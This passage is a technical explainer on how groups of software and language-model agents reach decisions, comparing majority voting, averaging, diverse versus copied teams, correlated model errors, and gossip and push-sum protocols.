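Hastie and Kameda reached a conclusion more favourable to voting in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (2005). They simulated nine group decision rules and compared how well each served the group. Majority and plurality rules performed about as well as averaging the members' individual judgements, which takes much more effort. Plurality also matched the rule of choosing the option that wins every head-to-head vote, with far less computation. A study of human groups confirmed the main findings.

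This doesn't contradict the proof that Sum beats Vote, since averaging can win every time but by too little to justify the extra work. A more serious objection, from the blog post *long live the majority* (2006), is that the simulated members were all equally expert. With unequal members, following the best one might win, as it does against the simple majority in Shapley and Grofman's example. The post adds that the effort of identifying that member could cancel the gain. Finding the best member usually takes less effort with software agents than with people, since a builder can run all the agents on the same test questions overnight.

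### Copies and diverse teams

The easiest way to get more agents is to run the same program several times. A uniform team consists of copies of one agent that differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that start off their random choices. A diverse team consists of agents with different methods or biases. Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe use a small example in *Multi-agent Team Formation* (2013) to show how weaker but different agents can beat copies of the best one. In the example, five agents face four equally common situations, and each agent makes the right choice in only two or three of them.

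| Situation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Votes for the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 3 of 5 |
| Second | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 3 of 5 |
| Third | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 3 of 5 |
| Fourth | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 3 of 5 |
| Agent's score | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | |

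The majority is right in all four situations. Copies of Agent 1 or Agent 4, the two best agents, are right in only three, however many copies vote. The diverse team also did better when Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe made each agent's choices slightly random, scoring 0.9907 against 0.7499 for copies of the best agent.

The diverse team gets this result because its mistakes are spread evenly. The agents make eight mistakes in all, two in each situation, and the team still decides correctly when two agents are wrong, but not when three are. If Agents 2, 3 and 5 all failed in the first two situations, and Agents 1 and 4 both failed in the third, every agent would have the same score as before, but the team would be right only half the time. Copies of the best agent would then beat it.

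Marcolino and colleagues also proved that a diverse team can beat copies of the best agent only if some other agent outperforms the best one in at least one situation. They checked this condition with programs that play the board game Go, using 100 board positions. Each of five weaker programs found the best move more often than Fuego, the strongest, in 17% to 26% of positions, although the difference was statistically significant in only 6% to 12%. The researchers defined the best move as the one Fuego chose when given fifty times its usual time. This probably favoured Fuego, so the test may have understated how often the weaker programs did better.

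*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) generalizes the example into a model with two stages of noise. In the first stage, an agent's method distorts the true ranking of the options in a given situation into a biased ranking, which all copies of the agent share. In the second stage, each copy's random search separately distorts the biased ranking again, and the result is that copy's vote. Voting among copies removes the noise from the second stage but not the bias they share.

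Suppose an agent chooses between two moves. Its method favours the right move in 70% of positions, and its random search then picks the favoured move 80% of the time. One agent is therefore right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. If different agents have independent biases, the two kinds of team compare as follows.

| Votes | Copies of one agent | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
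| 5 | 68% | 72% |
| 25 | 70% | 89% |

The copies can't get past 70%, while the different agents approach 100%. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers both columns. For uniform teams, there is a constant c above zero such that accuracy never exceeds 1 − c, whichever agent the builder copies and however many copies vote. This holds for any voting rule that treats the options alike, provided that every agent's method has at least some fixed chance of misplacing the best option. For diverse teams, accuracy approaches 1 as the number of different agents grows, under plurality and most other well-known rules. This requires that each agent be more likely, by some fixed margin, to rank a better option ahead of a worse one than the reverse, and that the agents' biases be drawn independently. The result for diverse teams is in effect the jury theorem applied to methods instead of votes, and it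 needs the same independence.

To test the model, the researchers created many agents by randomly changing Fuego's settings, and had teams play 1,000 games on a 9×9 board against the original program. With five agents, the diverse and uniform teams each won about 40% of their games, with no significant difference (p = 0.58). With 25 agents, the diverse team won 57% and the uniform team 45.9%. The uniform team consisted of copies of an agent picked at random from the diverse team, so 45.9% is an average over such teams, not the score of the best one.

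Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why the win rate was only 57%, far below 100%. The theorem is about single moves, but one bad move can lose a game. Also, agents made by adjusting one program may all play badly in the same positions. The second reason applies equally when a builder tries to make a diverse team by giving one language model five different prompts.

Diversity helps more when there are many ways to be wrong. *The Power of Teams that Disagree* (Marcolino, Xu and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three agents that are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.55 and 0.55. With two options, a majority vote among three copies of the best agent is right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.599 for the diverse team. Adding a third option splits the weaker agents' wrong votes, which raises the diverse team's accuracy to 0.657. The copies stay at 0.648 because the best agent in this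 example never picks the new option.

The same reversal occurred in Go, where a larger board has more possible moves. On a 9×9 board, a team of six different programs won 58.1% of its games, while a team of six copies of Fuego won 61.0%. On a 21×21 board, the diverse team won 72.1% and the copies won 65.8%, even though the diverse team's programs won only about 30% of their games on that board when they played alone. The diverse team's lead on the large board was highly statistically significant, but the copies' lead on the small board could have been due to chance.

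Averaging has its own version of the argument for diversity, and it needs no assumptions about independence. Setting c in the earlier formula for squared error to the true outcome, and dividing by n, gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the agents − spread of their answers

where the spread is the average squared distance from the mean. Take the forecasts 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26 again, and suppose the temperature turns out to be 20. The squared errors are 4, 4, 1, 16 and 36, which average 12.2. The spread is 56 divided by 5, or 11.2. The difference is 1, and the mean of 21 is indeed one degree off.

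Since the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the agents' average squared error. Majority voting has no such guarantee, as the row for agents at 0.4 shows. The mean can still easily be less accurate than the best agent. If the temperature is 26, the average squared error is 36.2 and the mean is five degrees off, while one agent is exactly right. Adding an agent that guesses wildly widens the spread but also raises the average squared error, so it doesn't necessarily help. The spread among copies of one agent comes only from their random seeds, so there is little to subtract from the average squared error.

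### How often language models make the same mistake

Most measurements suggest that a group of different language models is not a very diverse team, because the models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A builder who picks the best model from each company is therefore likely to get models that make similar errors.

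Later studies found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't be used to identify which one. The models' confidence may not help either. In a small exploratory test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some wrong answers and gave them with high confidence. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because the questions were faulty.

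Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Turning the variance formula around gives the number of independent agents that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

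This is 1.96 for the first five judges and 2.18 for all nine, and it would be 1/ρ, or about 2.6, for an unlimited number of similar judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. Even on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

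The right answer in this test was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. However, Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

An average correlation between pairs is still an incomplete guide to a vote. Consider two teams of three agents, each answering four questions.

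| Question | Wrong in Team A | Wrong in Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three agents | Nobody |
| 2 | Agent 1 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Agent 2 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 3 |

In both teams, each agent is wrong half the time and any two agents' errors are uncorrelated. Yet Team A's majority is right on three questions and Team B's on only one. A builder should therefore test the whole team on questions with known answers, count the majority's mistakes directly, and compare that count with the best member's.

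Counting the questions that every agent gets wrong is also useful, because no vote can get those right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) did this for 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted, though this was only 17 questions. In the test's multiple-choice science section, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model got the same ten wrong. When models can guess from a list, at least one is likely to pick the right answer, but that is of little use to the group if the other models outvote it.

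Mixing models of unequal quality usually reduced accuracy. Chen formed all 455 teams of three from 15 models, and on the harder questions the majority scored on average 10 percentage points below the team's best member. Diversity helped when the models were about equally accurate. Three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than three samples from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the samples. The advantage appeared in all 60 splits of the data, but on mathematics problems it shrank to 2 points and was no longer significant.

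Choosing models from different families is a common attempt at diversity, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it achieves so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model took a claim to be true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

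The formula can be used to compare ways of reducing shared errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

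## How to run averaging on messages alone

The formulas for the error of an average apply only if the group ends on the mean of its starting answers. A supervisor could compute that mean directly. Without a supervisor, the agents need to exchange messages without changing the total of their values, and some natural procedures do change it.

### Pairwise gossip

The simplest procedure that works is pairwise gossip, which Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, analysed for networks of any shape:

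1. Each agent takes its own starting answer as its first estimate of the mean.
2. At random times set by its own clock, an agent picks one of its neighbours, and the two exchange estimates.
3. Both replace their estimates with the midpoint.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until their estimates are close enough.

Suppose four agents start at 16, 18, 20 and 26 degrees, with a mean of 20.

| Meeting | A | B | C | D | Sum | Total squared distance from 20 |
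|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 18 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 56 |
| A and B | 17 | 17 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 54 |
| B and C | 17 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 26 | 80 | 49.5 |
| C and D | 17 | 18.5 | 22.25 | 22.25 | 80 | 21.4 |
| A and D | 19.625 | 18.5 | 22.25 | 19.625 | 80 | 7.6 |

The sum stays at 80 because one agent in each pair gains what the other loses. When two agents that differ by d meet, the squared distance falls by d²/2. C and D were 7.5 degrees apart, so their meeting reduced it by 28.1. If the network is connected and every pair of neighbours keeps meeting, the distance continues to fall towards zero. The agents therefore approach a common value, which must be 20 because the four values still add up to 80.

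Both agents must complete the update. If B receives A's estimate and moves to the midpoint, but B's reply never arrives, only B has moved and the sum of the estimates is wrong. The software should therefore treat each meeting as a single transaction and keep both agents out of other meetings until it ends. A meeting that fails for both agents only causes a delay.

Rounding can also change the sum. If agents at 18 and 19 both round their midpoint up to 19, they add a degree to the total. For agents that exchange whole numbers, *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (Dimakis, Kar and colleagues, 2010) describes preserving the total at every meeting. Here, one agent would take 18 and the other 19. The group's values then end up within one unit of each other, on either side of the mean. Adding random noise before rounding can bring the agents to exactly the same value, but it may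 be further from the mean.

### How the network affects speed

Boyd and colleagues proved that the speed of gossip depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes an average meeting. This eigenvalue measures how slowly the most persistent pattern of disagreement fades. Each meeting multiplies the expected squared distance from the mean by at most λ, so the group agrees faster when λ is further below 1.

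In a complete graph, any two agents can meet. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, λ = 1 − 1/(n − 1). In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, λ = 1 − (1 − cos(2π/n))/n. The table shows how many meetings are enough, on average, to reduce the agents' typical distance from the mean to a hundredth of its starting value.

| Agents | Complete graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 62 |
| 10 | 78 | 478 |
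| 100 | about 910 | about 467,000 |

Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the total number of meetings in a large complete graph, but multiplies it by about eight in a large ring. With 100 agents, each agent takes part in about 18 meetings in the complete graph and 9,300 in the ring. The ring is slow because a difference between its opposite sides can spread only from neighbour to neighbour, and it moves backwards as often as forwards.

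Gossip is a poor choice for a small group whose members can all reach one another. Five agents can send one another their starting answers in 20 messages and compute the mean exactly, while 32 gossip meetings take 64 messages and only approximate it. At this level of precision, gossip needs fewer messages once such a group has 18 or more agents. For 500 agents, it takes about 9,200 messages instead of 249,500.

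On a grid, a common layout for sensors, even a large group may do better without gossip. According to Dimakis and colleagues, the number of messages that gossip needs among n agents on a grid grows with n², as it would if every agent forwarded its value to all the others. Agents arranged in a tree could pass subtotals up the branches and send the mean back down, using a number of messages proportional to n. But this makes the agent at the root a temporary supervisor, and one broken link cuts off a branch. Dimakis and colleagues consider n² messages a lot to send to avoid these weaknesses. They also review faster versions of gossip, such as averaging all the estimates along a route through the network at once.

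*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* reports a test of both network shapes, the complete graph and the ring, on five language-model agents that had to agree on a software design, expressed as six numbers between 0 and 1. All the agents updated together in rounds, and a central program set the network and measured disagreement, so the group wasn't fully unsupervised. In theory, each round should have cut disagreement to 25% of its previous level in the complete graph and to at most 72.4% in the ring.

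| Model | Rounds in complete graph | Rounds in ring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5-Flash | 9 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9, just short of agreement | 13 |

The complete graph needed fewer rounds for all three models, though the Claude agents ran out of tokens with their disagreement at 0.055, slightly above the tolerance of 0.05. But its agents converged much more slowly than the calculation predicted. The Claude agents' disagreement fell only to about 0.76 of its previous level each round, and the GPT agents' disagreement rose in two late rounds. Agents in the ring read less per round, but the extra rounds offset most of that difference. The GPT agents read about 61,000 tokens in the ring and 68,000 in the complete graph.

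The mismatch probably arose because the models didn't compute averages. The program put the weights in their prompts as guidance, told them to compromise and let them choose new numbers. Nothing kept the total of those numbers constant, so the models could all agree on a number other than the mean. If a builder wants the mean, the language models should supply only the starting answers, and ordinary code should do the averaging.

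### Repeated weighted averaging

Instead of meeting in pairs, agents can average everything they hear in each round. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of this kind for how a panel of experts reaches agreement. Agent i gives agent j a fixed weight Wᵢⱼ, and each agent's weights, including the one for itself, are zero or more and add up to 1. If x(t) is the list of estimates after t rounds, then

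x(t + 1) = Wx(t)

The agents approach a common value if every agent's estimate can influence every other agent, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own estimate. The first condition rules out separate groups and stubborn agents. Without the second, two agents that start at 0 and 10 and always adopt each other's value will swap forever.

The final value is a weighted average of the starting answers, π₁x₁(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0). The influence weights π add up to 1 and satisfy

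πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢWᵢⱼ

An agent's influence depends on how much weight others give it and on how influential those others are. Google's PageRank scores web pages in a similar way. The final value is certain to be the mean only if all agents have equal influence, which requires each column of W to add up to 1 as well as each row.

For example, three agents, A, B and C, start at 24, 16 and 20, so their mean is 20. B and C both exchange estimates with A but not with each other. Each agent keeps half its weight for itself and divides the other half equally among its neighbours.

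| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 21 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 20.75 | 21.25 |

From the first round on, the gaps halve each time, and all three agents approach 21. The influence weights are ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C, so the limit is ½ × 24 + ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 20 = 21. A's forecast counts twice as much as either of the others only because A has two neighbours. Under this rule, an agent's influence is always proportional to its number of neighbours.

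To get the mean on the same network, each pair of neighbours should give each other the same weight. If A and B give each other ¼, A and C do the same, and every agent keeps the rest for itself, the columns add up to 1 and the agents' values approach 20. Two neighbours can choose a suitable weight without knowing the whole network by taking the larger of their neighbour counts, adding one, and dividing one by the result.

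Unequal influence can prevent a large group from becoming accurate. Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that if agents start with independent, unbiased estimates, a group's final value approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight approaches zero. For example, if every estimate has the same variance σ², the variance of the final value is σ²(π₁² + … + πₙ²), where πᵢ is agent i's influence weight. The sum in brackets is at least the square of the largest weight and at most the largest weight, so it approaches zero if and only if that weight does.

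In a star-shaped network, for example, every agent exchanges estimates only with a central agent. Under the rule in the table, the central agent has an influence of ½, however many others there are. If individual forecasts are typically off by two degrees, the group's final value is therefore typically off by at least one degree. With pairwise gossip over the same links, 25 agents would approach the mean of their forecasts, which is typically off by 0.4 degrees.

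### One-way messages

Many agent systems send messages without waiting for a reply. Suppose two agents hold 0 and 10, and an agent that receives a message moves halfway towards the value in it. If the agent at 0 sends the first message, the pair becomes (0, 5), and the mean falls from 5 to 2.5. If the agent at 10 sends it, the pair becomes (5, 10), and the mean rises to 7.5. The mean can drift in the same way among Maleszka's agents, because an agent integrates the answers it has received while the senders keep theirs.

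Further messages don't correct this. Each one halves the gap between the two agents by keeping either the lower or the upper half of the interval. If each agent is equally likely to send next, the pair is equally likely to end at any value from 0 to 10, with an expected value of 5.

In larger groups, the shifts partly cancel. If any agent may message any other at random, the final value has a variance of s²/(n + 1) around the mean of the starting answers, where n is the number of agents and s² is the average squared distance of the starting answers from their mean. For the five forecasts 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26, s² is 11.2, so the group typically ends about 1.4 degrees from the mean of 21. With the same spread, 100 agents would end about a third of a degree away. If the agents' errors are independent, this extra variance is almost as large as the variance of the mean, so a large group that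 uses one-way messages is only about as accurate as the exact mean of the answers from half as many agents.

Gerencsér and Hendrickx (2015) explain in *Push sum with transmission failures* that ordinary averaging generally can't reach the mean when messages are one-way and asynchronous. Changing the weights can't solve this problem, because the sender's value stays the same, so any change in the receiver's value also changes the total.

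### The push-sum repair

Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke solved this problem in 2003 in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* by giving each agent a second number. In their method, now called push-sum, each agent starts with its own answer as its value and a weight of 1. To send a message, an agent halves both numbers, keeps one half of each and sends the other. The receiver adds the halves it receives to its own value and weight. At any time, an agent's estimate of the mean is its value divided by its weight.

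| Message | A's value | A's weight | A's estimate | B's value | B's weight | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 6.67 |
| B to A | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 6.67 |
| A to B | 2.5 | 0.625 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.375 | 5.45 |
| B to A | 6.25 | 1.3125 | 4.76 | 3.75 | 0.6875 | 5.45 |

The values always add up to 10 and the weights to 2. If both estimates approach the same number c, each agent's value approaches c times its weight, so the sum of the values approaches 2c. Since that sum is always 10, c must be 5. This works even though the sum of the estimates is not constant.

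The original method worked in common rounds, in which each agent sent half its value and weight to another agent chosen at random from the whole group. Bénézit, Blondel and colleagues, in *Weighted Gossip*, proved that the idea also works with asynchronous, one-way messages. Information must be able to get from any agent to any other, and each agent must always keep part of its value and weight. The proof covers random message patterns whose statistics don't change over time, but it doesn't establish how fast the estimates converge.

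Push-sum can also compute a weighted mean. If an agent's answer should count three times as much as the others, it starts with three times its answer and a weight of 3. The same procedure can count votes if each agent starts with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Lost messages are more serious in push-sum than in pairwise gossip because the value and weight they carry are permanently lost. If the first message from A to B disappears, A holds a value of 0 and a weight of 0.5, while B still has 10 and 1. The totals are now 10 and 1.5, so both agents approach 6.67 even if every later message arrives. Gerencsér and Hendrickx proved that when messages disappear at random in a group where any agent can message any other, the agents still agree quickly, but on a random value that is generally not the mean. The agents therefore can't detect the error by checking whether they agree.

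Agents can recover from lost messages if each message contains the running total of everything the sender has sent to that receiver. The receiver subtracts the last total it saw and adds the difference, so the next message that arrives makes up for any that were lost. This requires each agent to identify its neighbours and store a total for every link. This method doesn't help if an agent crashes permanently, because its current value and weight are lost. An early crash can shift the result a lot, but a late one has little effect because the agent's estimate is already close to the mean.

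### Letting trained models weight one another

Sometimes the group should not aim for the plain mean, because some agents know more than others about a particular question. Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, in *Test-Time Collective Prediction*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, use DeGroot's procedure to find suitable weights without a supervisor or a shared set of test questions. Each agent has a trained model and its own private data. When a new case arrives, the agents proceed as follows:

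1. Each agent finds the cases in its own data that most resemble the new one.
2. It asks the other agents' models to predict those cases and calculates each model's mean squared error, as well as its own model's.
3. It gives each model a weight proportional to one divided by that error, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. The agents predict the new case and repeatedly average their predictions with these weights until they agree.

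A model with a squared error of 1 gets four times the weight of a model with a squared error of 4. The agents recalculate the weights for every case, so a model can have a lot of influence on cases like those it was trained on and little on others.

In a simulation, five agents each trained a straight-line model on a different part of a curve. The group's mean squared error was about a hundredth of the best single model's. Fixed weights could not have fit the curve, because a fixed combination of straight lines is another straight line.

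The researchers then tested 15 combinations of real data and model type, and the method beat plain averaging in all of them. Plain averaging's squared error was 0.1% to 96% higher, with a median of 4%. The largest differences came from linear models that predicted computer activity. However, the researchers had partly sorted the data by outcome before dividing it among the agents, so that the agents would have different expertise. In separate tests on one dataset, the method's advantage shrank as the agents became more alike.

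Most of the improvement seems to come from weighting models by their accuracy on similar cases, whether or not the agents judge that accuracy themselves. A comparison method with access to extra shared data also weighted models this way, and its squared error ranged from 1.7% lower to 5.8% higher than that of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' method. When it instead gave each model one fixed weight based on overall accuracy, it did worse than their method in all 15 combinations, by up to 90%.

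The researchers also proved that, with enough data, the influence weights approach the best possible ones if the agents' errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. This guarantee doesn't cover agents with correlated errors. For example, if two agents are copies of the same model, each gets full weight for its accuracy, so their shared mistakes count twice.

Another weakness is that each agent judges its own model on the data used to train it. A model that has memorised this data will show almost no error, so the agent will give it nearly all the weight. That model will then barely change while the other agents' models move towards it. A builder can avoid this by having each agent set aside some cases before training and judge models only on those.

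The method also needs many more messages than plain averaging, because every agent must query every other model about several past cases before the group can answer one new question. The extra messages are easier to justify for small statistical models than for language models. To check whether one agent has too much influence, the group can leave out each agent in turn and recompute the answer. This requires no new predictions, because the agents can reuse the errors they have already calculated.

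## How to run majority voting on messages alone

Unlike averaging, majority voting does not need to preserve a total, so agents can send one-way messages, and a lost message only makes the receiver wait longer for its next vote. But without a preserved total, the result may not reflect the starting answers. The group almost always becomes unanimous, sometimes on an option that most agents did not start with.

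### The procedure

In Maleszka's version, each agent starts with its own answer and then does the following:

1. At irregular times, it sends its current answer to another agent, picked at random (sometimes with a preference for "friends"), and expects no reply.
2. It stores the answers that other agents send to it.
3. Once it has gathered a set number of votes, its own included, it adopts the dominant value among them.
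4. It starts gathering again.

The agents also need a rule for ties. The simplest is to pick one of the tied values at random.

An agent that counts votes from messages alone may count answers that their senders have since abandoned, or count one sender several times. *Physics of Agents* (2026) prevents the double counting in an experiment with 32 language-model agents by having each agent read only the most recent message from each neighbour. The agents update one at a time, and even the most recent message can be out of date, because an agent sends its current answer just before it chooses a new one.

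### Two options and three votes

Suppose a share p of a large group holds option A, the rest hold B, and each agent gathers three votes: its own and two from random agents. An agent at A keeps its answer unless both messages are for B, which has probability (1 − p)². An agent at B switches only if both messages are for A, which has probability p². After every agent has integrated once, the expected share at A is

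p[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p)p² = 3p² − 2p³

This is also the jury theorem's formula for three voters. If 60% of the agents start at A, the share grows as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at A | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |

The share p stays the same only if 3p² − 2p³ = p, which is true when p is 0, ½ or 1. The even split is unstable, because each round multiplies a small distance from ½ by about 1.5. Unanimity is stable. If 10% of the agents disagree with the rest, the expected share who disagree falls to 2.8% after one round.

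The table assumes that all agents integrate at the same moment. Irregular timing changes the numbers only slightly. If one random agent integrates at a time, the share at A reaches about 0.986 after an average of six integrations per agent.

Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, designed a group with the same pattern of one unstable even split and two stable unanimous outcomes. Their agents have a setting for how much attention they give one another. The group stays deadlocked below a critical level of attention and picks a side above it. In the honeybee model that inspired the design, the critical level is lower when the options are better, so a swarm with two poor nest sites may wait for a third. The three-vote rule has no such setting and breaks the deadlock even when both options are poor.

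### Copying a single agent

In an even simpler procedure, called the voter model, each agent adopts whatever answer it receives. If a share p of the agents hold A, a random message is for A with probability p, so the expected share stays at p. The actual share drifts at random until the group is unanimous. Since the expected share never changes, A's chance of winning equals its starting share. An option with 60% support therefore wins 60% of the time, however large the group.

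Gathering two votes is no better if the agents break ties at random. An agent whose own answer differs from the one it receives picks either at random, so the expected share is again p. Three is the smallest number of votes that favours the majority. Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues (2013), in *Simple Dynamics for Plurality Consensus*, note that a group whose agents look at fewer than three others can settle on the minority option even when the majority starts with a large lead. They also proved that majority voting is the only rule using three or fewer inputs that reliably finds the leading option when its lead, as a share of the group, shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

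Copying is also slow. *Asynchronous 3-Majority Dynamics with Many Opinions* (Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2024) studies groups in which one random agent updates at a time. It cites results that copying takes on the order of n² updates for n agents, while three-vote majority takes on the order of n log n with two options. For 500 agents split about evenly, that is roughly 350 updates per agent for copying and 12 for three-vote majority. Three-vote majority would then take about 12,000 messages in total, compared with 249,500 if every agent sent its starting answer to every other agent.

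### How often the leading option wins

With three votes, the next agent to change its answer moves to A with probability p, compared with always one half under copying. This small advantage adds up over many steps. If messages show the senders' current answers, following the odds step by step until the group is unanimous gives the exact probability that an option wins. For an option that starts with i of n agents, it equals the probability of getting fewer than i heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

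| Agents | Agents that start at A | A wins with three votes | A wins with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 69% | 60% |
| 25 | 15 | 85% | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 98% | 60% |
| 500 | 300 | above 99.99% | 60% |

The lead an option needs grows with the square root of the group's size, n, so it shrinks as a share of the group. To win 98% of the time, an option needs 60 supporters out of 100 but only 5,100 out of 10,000. Theorems usually require a slightly larger lead, on the order of √(n log n), because they guarantee that the risk of a wrong result approaches zero as the group grows.

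Because such small leads are enough, unanimity is weak evidence that the agents had any information about the right answer. If 500 agents choose between two options by tossing coins, the number choosing option A will typically be about 11 above or below 250. From a start of 261 to 239, the process produces a unanimous group, and in about 84% of cases the group agrees on the option that was ahead by luck. This applies to simulations like Maleszka's, where the agents start with random answers.

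When the agents' starting answers carry some information, local voting loses part of it. Suppose each of 25 agents is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A full count of their starting answers gives the right answer about 85% of the time, while local voting with three votes does so about 76% of the time. Local voting is less accurate because its result depends on chance in who messages whom as well as in the starting answers. In general, local voting with three votes is about as accurate as a full count of half as many agents, which is the same loss that one-way messages cause in averaging.

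A builder who needs the true majority can avoid this loss by counting the votes with push-sum, but then lost messages become a problem again. Local voting tolerates errors better, since agents that end up with a wrong answer by accident are soon outvoted. Becchetti and colleagues showed that even if an adversary rewrites a few agents' answers in every round, nearly all the agents settle on the option that led at the start, provided its lead was large enough.

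### How many votes to gather

In Maleszka's simulations, agents that gathered fewer votes were more likely to change their answers in the long term. The proposed explanation is that a larger set of votes more closely reflects how the whole group is divided. Whether the observation is correct depends on how one measures the rate of change.

In an evenly split group, an agent that counts three votes, its own and two messages, switches if both messages oppose it, which has probability 0.25. An agent that counts 21 votes switches if at least 11 of the 20 messages oppose it, which has probability 0.41. The agent with three votes is less likely to switch when it integrates because its own vote is a third of the total and often decides the result.

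| | 3 votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received per integration | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of switching per integration | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Chance of switching per message received | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Growth of a small lead per round | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| Chance that an option with 261 of 500 agents wins | 84% | about 96% |

But an agent that needs 20 messages integrates only a tenth as often as one that needs two, so it switches about a sixth as often per message received. Maleszka's observation therefore holds for changes over time, as the phrase "long term" suggests, but not for single integrations.

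The explanation is correct only for agents already in the majority. If 60% of the group holds A, an agent that holds A leaves it with probability 0.16 when it gathers three votes and 0.13 when it gathers 21. But an agent that holds B switches to A with probability 0.36 when it gathers three votes and 0.76 when it gathers 21. Gathering more votes makes both agents more likely to follow the majority.

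The number of votes an agent collects before each update also affects how fast the group agrees, and the effect depends on whether speed is measured in rounds or messages. *On the h-majority dynamics with many opinions* (d'Amore, D'Archivio and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with two options, an extra vote per update never makes the group slower to agree, measured in rounds where each agent receives all its votes at once. If messages arrive one by one, the lead near an even split grows about half as fast per message with 21 votes per update as with three. In that case, the advantage of using more votes is that the option that starts ahead wins more often.

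Collecting an even number of votes wastes a message when agents break ties at random. With two options, the expected share after an integration is the same for four votes as for three, so the fourth message only adds delay.

### More than two options

With many options, the leading one may have far less than half the votes. Becchetti and colleagues derived what happens when each agent looks at three random agents and picks one of the three answers at random if they all differ. If option j has a share aⱼ, its expected share in the next round is

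aⱼ(1 + aⱼ − S)

where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares. An option therefore grows if its share is larger than S and shrinks if it is smaller. With two options, the formula reduces to 3p² − 2p³. It makes no difference to the expected share whether an agent counts its own vote and two others or three random votes, because a randomly chosen agent's own answer is itself a random vote.

Suppose one of ten options starts with 19% of the agents and each of the others with 9%. S is then 0.109, so in the first round the leading option grows to 20.5% and each of the others shrinks to 8.8%. The leading option passes 98% after 12 rounds. With two options and the same ten-point lead, 55% to 45%, it passes 98% after seven rounds.

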